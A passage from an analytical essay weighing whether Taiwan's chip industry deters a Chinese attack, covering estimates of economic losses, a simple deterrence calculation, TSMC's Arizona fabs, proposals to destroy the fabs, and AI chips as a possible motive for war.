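| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | Blockade | 50% US tariffs, 25% allied tariffs | −5.3% | −8.9% | −3.2% |

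These are all first-year losses. China's economy was worth about $18 trillion when the first study appeared, so its loss in a war would have been about $3 trillion, or 30 percent of the world total. On the 2026 figures, it would lose about $2 trillion, or a fifth of the world total.

The 2024 estimate for a war assumes that Washington persuades its allies to join in severe sanctions, so it cannot refute Mastro's view that they would hold back. The 2026 estimate assumes a milder allied response, with tariffs instead of an embargo. It also assumes that China halts its own chip exports, which leaves more chips for Chinese factories. These changes probably explain part of the drop in China's estimated loss from 16.7 to 11 percent.

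In both studies, production falls in proportion to the supply of chips. Stockpiles and substitutes could reduce the damage, but a shortage of one irreplaceable chip can stop a whole production line. In the 2026 study, the loss to world GDP in a war would exceed 15 percent if every chip-dependent industry stopped completely. Bloomberg's economists think a war might last only a few months, but they calculate losses over a full year to compare them with those from other crises.

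Another frequently quoted figure comes from the Atlantic Council (2023), which estimated with Rhodium Group that severe G7 sanctions could disrupt more than $3 trillion in trade and financial flows. Disrupted flows are not the same as lost output, and the disruption would happen only if governments chose to impose the sanctions.

### Losses that need no sanctions

Mastro argues that the response to an invasion would be mild because other countries are reluctant to punish China. But an attack or a blockade could halt production at TSMC's fabs whatever those countries decide.

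Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (December 2022) comes closest to isolating this kind of loss. Its analysts assumed a blockade that stopped all of Taiwan's trade but brought no sanctions or military response. They found well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, including up to $1.6 trillion a year in revenue for companies that rely on Taiwanese chips. Because these figures measure activity at risk, the loss of GDP could be smaller. The analysts did not calculate China's share, but concluded that losing the chips would "virtually guarantee" a major shock to its manufacturing and wider economy.

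Bloomberg's 2026 figures point the same way. China loses 8.9 percent of GDP in a blockade and 11 percent in a war, although the trade measures are far lighter in the blockade. The economists attribute the blockade losses mainly to missing chips. But the gap of about two points does not measure how much damage sanctions would add, because where a chip shortage and lost exports hit the same industry, the model counts only the larger loss. Sanctions therefore seem to do little to industries the shortage has already crippled.

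Other private losses would also come quickly. CSIS's *Scared Strait* predicts that investors would start selling in the opening hours of a crisis. Rhodium expects banks to cut the short-term credit that finances trade with China. These losses would still depend partly on governments, because investors and banks would be reacting in part to sanctions they expected.

Disrupted shipping could also cause automatic losses. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Taiwan, China, and the Threat of War*, Sacks said that the world's busiest shipping lanes would halt the moment a blockade or invasion began. In a chapter of *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Glaser, Greitens and colleagues, 2025), Logan Wright and Charlie Vest of Rhodium are less alarmed about a minor conflict, noting that ships could sail east of Taiwan at little extra cost. Buyers of TSMC's most advanced chips would have no similar workaround.

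Wright and Vest also give reasons to doubt that the chip loss would always be severe. Companies hold enough chips to last several weeks, while Taiwan reportedly stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas. Wright and Vest think Taiwan would probably give in to a blockade before these chips ran out, unless other countries intervened. (Mastro thought in 2024 that Taiwan could hold out for at least 45 days.) If Taiwan gave in early and the fabs were intact, China might suffer only a brief shortage.

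A customs quarantine could cost China even less. In *The Real Threat to Taiwan*, Freymann (2026) expects nearly all shipping companies and airlines to accept Chinese inspections, partly because insurers would not cover those that refused. Taiwan could then go on exporting chips on terms set by Beijing. The automatic penalty is therefore much more reliable against an invasion than against a quarantine.

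Even then, the shortage might hurt China's rivals more. In Bloomberg's 2026 war scenario, Chinese factories have 30 percent fewer chips than they need, while production outside China falls by 75 percent in advanced electronics and 65 percent in other industries that use chips. This partly supports Mastro's suggestion that China could gain an advantage by depriving the United States of Taiwanese chips. But China's total GDP loss is still much larger than America's, so any advantage would be relative and very expensive.

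### How a secondary cost can still deter

Mastro wrote that economics was unlikely to determine Beijing's decision, but even a secondary economic cost can prevent a war, as a simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds, *V* the value to China of controlling Taiwan, *F* the loss to China if the attack fails, and *K* the economic cost to China whether it wins or loses. Lost chips and trade count toward *K* because ChinaTalk's *War for Taiwan* concludes that even a fairly smooth military victory would probably leave China much worse off economically.

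If leaving things as they are is worth zero, the expected gain from attacking is *pV* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *K*. China attacks when that is positive, which means when

*p* > (*F* + *K*) / (*V* + *F*)

Suppose the prize (*V*) is worth 100, the loss from failure (*F*) is 300 and the economic cost (*K*) is 20. China attacks only if it puts its chance of success above 80 percent. Doubling *K* to 40 raises that threshold to 85 percent. If Xi's generals put the chance at 83 percent, the extra economic cost prevents the war, although it is much smaller than either the prize or the loss from failure. It would not change his decision at 70 percent, when he would hold back anyway, or at 95 percent, when he would still attack.

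If the political stakes are ten times larger, with *V* at 1,000 and *F* at 3,000, the same rise in *K* lifts the threshold only from 75.5 to 76 percent. Xi still counts the loss, but it changes his decision only if the odds of success fall within that half-point. Mastro's argument implies that his situation is close to this case.

Economic cost rules out an attack, whatever China's chance of winning, only when that cost (*K*) exceeds the value of victory (*V*), because even certain victory would then be a net loss. Mastro had this kind of threat in mind when she wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the loss of China's rejuvenation was the most effective deterrent.

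The calculation can also include the loss *W* that Xi expects China to suffer by waiting, which is subtracted from the numerator. With *V* at 100, *F* at 300 and *K* at 40, a *W* of 40 lowers the threshold from 85 to 75 percent, the same as if there were no economic cost. Fear of losing Taiwan permanently could therefore cancel the effect of the chips.

Mastro allows that costs can matter. In her 2021 answer, she credited Washington with convincing Beijing both that an attack would fail and that China "would pay a hefty price for trying." She and her critics disagree about how large the costs must be, relative to Taiwan's value to Beijing, to deter an attack.

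Published research does not settle whether economic costs would deter Beijing. Wright and Vest write that costs in the trillions would not necessarily deter a leadership that had decided on a major war. But they began by assuming that a major war would happen only if Beijing was already committed enough to treat economics as secondary, so this conclusion does not independently support Mastro. They think costs would restrain Beijing much more in a limited conflict, because China's weak domestic demand leaves it dependent on foreign buyers. Exports equal about 20 percent of its GDP. Bonnie Glaser, who edited the report they contributed to, notes that she did not ask contributors to put themselves in Xi's position.

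The best evidence would be internal Chinese assessments that weighed chip losses alongside the military odds, and a decision that changed because of those assessments. If the expected chip shortage led Xi to postpone an operation his generals had endorsed, the lower-stakes case would be closer to the truth. If he approved an operation after accepting an estimate as severe as Bloomberg's, the higher-stakes case would be closer.

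China's visible preparations are harder to interpret. Rhodium reports that Beijing is making its economy more resilient to sanctions, which suggests that it takes the economic cost of war seriously but also reduces the cost of a future attack. If China became more willing to risk war as it relied less on Taiwanese chips, while its confidence in the PLA stayed the same, that would be better evidence that the chips had been deterring it. But the PLA is improving while China builds up its own chip industry, so it would be hard to tell which change had made Beijing bolder.

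## Whether chips strengthen American commitment to Taiwan

Even if China would accept losing TSMC's chips, the chips could still protect Taiwan by giving the United States a reason to defend it. Mastro has written more about this possibility than about China's need for chips. She discusses it mainly in a chapter of *Silicon Triangle* (edited by Diamond, Ellis and Schell, 2023), which she wrote with Templeman, one of her critics in 2021.

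### What Templeman and Mastro propose

Templeman and Mastro want Americans to "resist a transactional view" of Taiwan's role. American interest in the island, they write, is older than its chip companies and will outlast any particular supply chain. They describe the belief that Washington must defend Taiwan to keep its chip supply as common in Taiwan, where TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, has called the industry "a holy mountain range protecting the country." They grant this belief some empirical basis, but the chapter does not argue for it.

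Templeman and Mastro see chips mainly as an opening for closer relations between the United States and Taiwan. Anxiety about chip supplies had drawn much more attention to Taiwan in Washington and pushed a cautious bureaucracy to deal with the island even on unrelated matters. They wanted both governments to use that attention to build business, research, academic and defence ties, which they argue help "deepen US commitments to Taiwan's democracy" and deter attempts to end it.

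Several of the chapter's proposals would help companies and researchers. Taiwanese engineers at TSMC's Arizona plant faced income tax in both countries because the United States had no tax treaty with Taiwan, whose government it does not recognise. The chapter calls for an agreement to fix this, along with a free-trade deal, joint research, joint exercises simulating a supply-chain breakdown, and more places for Taiwanese students on American master's courses. The number of Taiwanese students at US universities fell from about 28,000 in 2001 to 20,000 in 2021.

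Templeman and Mastro also proposed ways to help Taiwan survive an attack or a blockade. Taiwan required a reserve of only eight days' natural gas, and TSMC alone used nearly a tenth of the island's electricity in 2022. They wanted the US Department of Energy and the national laboratories to help make the power supply more resilient. They also wanted American and Taiwanese defence firms to form a task force to clear the way for building US weapons in Taiwan. American arms deliveries were running years late, and Taiwan's factories were already good at electronics and precision manufacturing.

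### The conflict with her earlier view

In 2021, Mastro argued that Chinese leaders already assumed the United States would fight, so further proof of American resolve would add little. Two years later, she and Templeman concluded that Taiwan most needed "a clear demonstration of commitment" from the United States. The two positions are hard to reconcile as advice about what deters Beijing.

Some of the conflict disappears if the proposals are judged by their effects. Weapons built in Taiwan do not have to cross an ocean during a war, and a sturdier power grid would let the island hold out longer. Both would make an invasion harder to win, whatever Beijing believes about American resolve, and this is the kind of deterrence Mastro preferred in 2021.

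The show of commitment may also be meant partly for people in Taiwan. Templeman and Mastro want leaders to build "the capabilities and the confidence of their people" to withstand pressure, and they worry about Chinese claims that the United States is not serious about defending the island. People who expect to be abandoned may give in early, so reassuring them could help Taiwan resist even if Beijing learned nothing new from it. But Templeman and Mastro also call ending Taiwan's isolation critical to deterring China from using force.

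The wording may come partly from Templeman, who had raised chips as a reason to defend Taiwan at the 2021 Commission hearing. The chapter does not show who wrote which part.

A second conflict is harder to dismiss. The chapter calls for symbolic as well as substantive help, and accepts that a tax agreement could bring condemnation from Beijing. But later in 2023, Mastro reported that Chinese officials worried much more about political gestures towards Taiwan than about American deployments. By that reasoning, it is safer to use the attention that chips have brought for building weapons and storing fuel than for anything that makes Taiwan look more like a recognised state.

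The case for academic and commercial ties is the weakest part of the chapter. Templeman and Mastro offer no evidence that such ties make Americans more willing to fight for a partner. The United States has had far more extensive academic and commercial ties with China, but these have not made the two countries allies.

### Pottinger's alternative

Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, made a different recommendation in the volume that Diamond and colleagues edited. He doubted that the silicon shield was working and wrote that, if one existed, "Beijing does not yet fear it." Some nationalist commentators in China treated the fabs as a reason to invade, mistakenly assuming that China could nationalise them and keep them running.

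Pottinger wanted to make Beijing more afraid of the economic shock. He describes a decision to attack as an act of optimism, because Xi would have to believe that war would gain him more than peace and that he could manage the consequences. Xi might be less confident of managing them if China still depended on foreign chip technology. Pottinger therefore proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stop selling China the equipment to make logic chips between 16 and 28 nm, as well as the most advanced ones. He also wanted to restrict the power supplies, vacuum systems and other parts that Chinese toolmakers buy abroad. China could still buy most finished chips. The aim was to keep China from gaining the power to cut off everyone else's chip supply, a position he compared to OPEC's.

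Pham and Scholten also want China to remain dependent, but they would restrict its access to chip technology much less, so that it still has something to lose. Pottinger's approach also gives Beijing a strong reason to build its own tools. He concedes that export controls usually delay a rival and seldom stop it. China is on course to supply itself with chips at 28 nm and above, so much of the dependence he hoped to preserve is disappearing.

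Pottinger and Mastro agree more about Beijing's priorities than their remedies suggest. Pottinger thought semiconductors were unlikely to be a primary factor in a decision to invade, and he considered military strength a core part of deterrence. His plan could still matter if Xi were close to undecided about invading, but if Mastro is right, there is little reason to expect it to stop a leader who thought he could win.

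### TSMC's factories in Arizona

If American dependence on Taiwan's fabs protects the island, building fabs in the United States might weaken that protection. TSMC's planned US investment grew from $12 billion in May 2020 to more than $65 billion in 2024 and $165 billion in March 2025, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026). In July 2026, TSMC added another $100 billion, which the Department of Commerce (2026) presented as a result of a US-Taiwan trade deal announced that January. The department says the deal provides for $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring other parts of the supply chain to the United States.

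The total is now $265 billion, although some reports put it higher. On 4 December 2026, President Trump and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, broke ground on a fifth fab in Phoenix, where Trump said the investment had reached $365 billion. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) also reported a new pledge. But a TSMC spokesperson said afterwards that the total had not changed, according to The Phoenix Focal's *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026). Wei had been referring to the $100 billion from July.

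Washington has asked Taiwan for an even split of chip production as well as for factories. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told the television network NewsNation in September 2025 that he had proposed the split. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said a few days later that her negotiators had never agreed to it and would not. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026), Taiwan's government promised after the July 2026 pledge to work to keep that technology at home.

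People in Taiwan who oppose moving chip production to the United States fear that it removes a reason for Americans to fight. Templeman and Mastro acknowledge that the move could signal less interest in Taiwan's safety and so weaken deterrence, but they support more Taiwanese manufacturing in the United States because they see it as one of the ties between the two countries. Raymond Greene, who heads the American Institute in Taiwan, Washington's unofficial embassy, called TSMC's July pledge a sign of confidence in the relationship, according to Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026). Greene's job is to promote that relationship, so his approval is to be expected.

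Lutnick made a more substantial argument, that the United States could hardly protect Taiwan while relying on it for nearly all its chips, and that after an even split in production it would still need Taiwan for the other half. He had an obvious interest in attracting the factories, but he identified a real weakness in the silicon shield argument. Fighting for Taiwan would probably shut down the fabs, so if Washington cared only about chips, it might prefer a settlement that kept them running under Chinese influence, especially during a blockade or quarantine. A country with its own chip supply could more easily sustain a long war.

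For now, the Arizona fabs reduce American dependence only slightly. The first has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, and Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from the campus this year. The second is due to start volume production of 3 nm chips in 2027, but TSMC already sells 2 nm chips made in Taiwan. The company expects to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment worldwide in 2026, so the full $265 billion equals more than four years of investment at that rate. The fifth fab is meant to make 1.4 nm chips, which would narrow the technological gap unless Taiwan moved ahead again in the meantime.

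Mastro's argument implies that TSMC's fabs in Phoenix will not lead Beijing to invade, but their effect on Washington is less certain. If Chinese leaders are already sure the United States will fight, another American motive for fighting deters them very little. But removing a motive could matter a great deal if it made them doubt that assumption, because American forces are central to the military obstacle she thinks restrains Xi. The assumption may also be weaker than it was in 2021. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) cite political dysfunction in Washington and public weariness with foreign wars as reasons to doubt American willingness to fight.

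### Threatening to destroy the fabs

In "Broken Nest", a 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed using TSMC to threaten China directly. They argued that the United States could no longer count on defeating an invasion without intolerable losses. They wanted to replace deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment, and to make Taiwan "positively costly to maintain" for an occupier.

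McKinney and Harris's plan, as The National Interest summarises it, had four parts: a stronger Taiwanese defence, a resistance campaign prepared in advance, the destruction of TSMC's facilities if China invaded, and a response by America's regional allies. They expected the loss of TSMC to paralyse China's high-tech industries in the middle of a war, with damage that would last for years and might undermine the Communist Party's legitimacy. They also wanted Washington to reassure Beijing that holding back would not mean losing Taiwan for good.

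Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, later supported destroying the fabs. He compared it to Britain's decision to sink the French fleet after France surrendered to Nazi Germany.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* makes three objections to the threat. First, China would want Taiwan just as much if the island were a poor farming society, and would attack only after accepting the economic consequences. Second, the threat helps Chinese propaganda. In February 2023, state media accused the Biden administration of planning Taiwan's destruction, and Foreign Minister Qin Gang repeated the charge the next month. Third, an American embargo on machines and support would be enough to disable the fabs without explosives.

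The third objection is persuasive about preventing China from using the fabs, but less so about deterrence. Governments might hesitate to impose an embargo or might later relax it, whereas Beijing could not hope to reverse the demolition of a fab. The threat of demolition would add most if Taiwan gave in before serious fighting and the fabs survived, since a battle would probably halt production anyway. But a government that had surrendered to spare its people would have little reason to destroy their most important industry.

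The National Interest article also doubted that Beijing would believe the threat or do nothing while it took effect, since China was already trying to make more of its own chips. It noted that TSMC has fabs in China too, and asked whether Taiwan would have to destroy those as well. Templeman and Mastro called Chinese claims that the United States planned to destroy TSMC's equipment "corrosive" and said the claims had found some resonance in Taiwan. Talk of demolition is meant to strengthen deterrence by punishment, but it weakens deterrence by denial if it makes Taiwanese people less willing to resist.

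That is a poor trade if Mastro is right about Xi. She expects him to accept heavy losses if he thinks he can win, so ruined fabs would deter him only as part of a much larger catastrophe for China. The reassurance in McKinney and Harris's plan fits her argument much better, because she fears that Xi will take greater risks if he concludes that China is losing Taiwan permanently.

### AI chips as a reason to attack

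Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the second route could also weaken deterrence. If the United States depends on Taiwan for the chips behind its lead in artificial intelligence, China could slow its rival by cutting off the supply. Mastro had raised the general idea in 2021, suggesting that China might take the island and deprive Americans of chips.

In their August 2025 article, they argue that AI makes this advantage much larger. Nvidia and other American companies design nearly all the most powerful AI chips, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. US export controls have cut China off from many of these chips, so China has less to lose if the fabs stop. Chinese developers were already short of computing power, and DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, delayed a model because of the shortage. If Beijing came to believe the United States was about to gain a decisive lead, it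 might see stopping the fabs as its best chance to catch up.

They also think an attack would do less damage to American AI as the United States becomes less dependent on Taiwan. Chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins several pieces of silicon into one processor. They did not expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. The period before then includes 2027, the year by which Xi has told the PLA to be ready to invade, and presidential elections in both Taiwan and the United States in 2028. TSMC's move to Arizona could therefore make Taiwan less of a target in the long run while giving China a reason to act sooner.

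An attack would not erase the American lead at once, because chips already in data centres would keep working. China would also suffer the wider economic damage of a war. Since the article appeared, Washington has made it easier for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, so they have more to lose from an attack.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves say that politics will remain the most important factor in Beijing's decision. For the same reason that chips do little to deter an attack, the prospect of harming American AI would do little to encourage one. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an economic loss of 20 meant that China would attack only if it put its chance of success above 80 percent. If Beijing valued the harm to American AI enough to cancel that loss, the threshold would fall to 75 percent. But if the political stakes were ten times larger, as Mastro's argument suggests,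 it would fall only from 75.5 to 75 percent.

AI could matter much more if it changed the military odds, which Mastro considers decisive. If Chinese leaders thought American AI would soon make an invasion impossible, they might attack while they still expected to win, even if they placed no economic value on TSMC. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell whether Xi expects such a breakthrough. China's emphasis on practical uses of AI, such as robotics, suggests he may not expect one.
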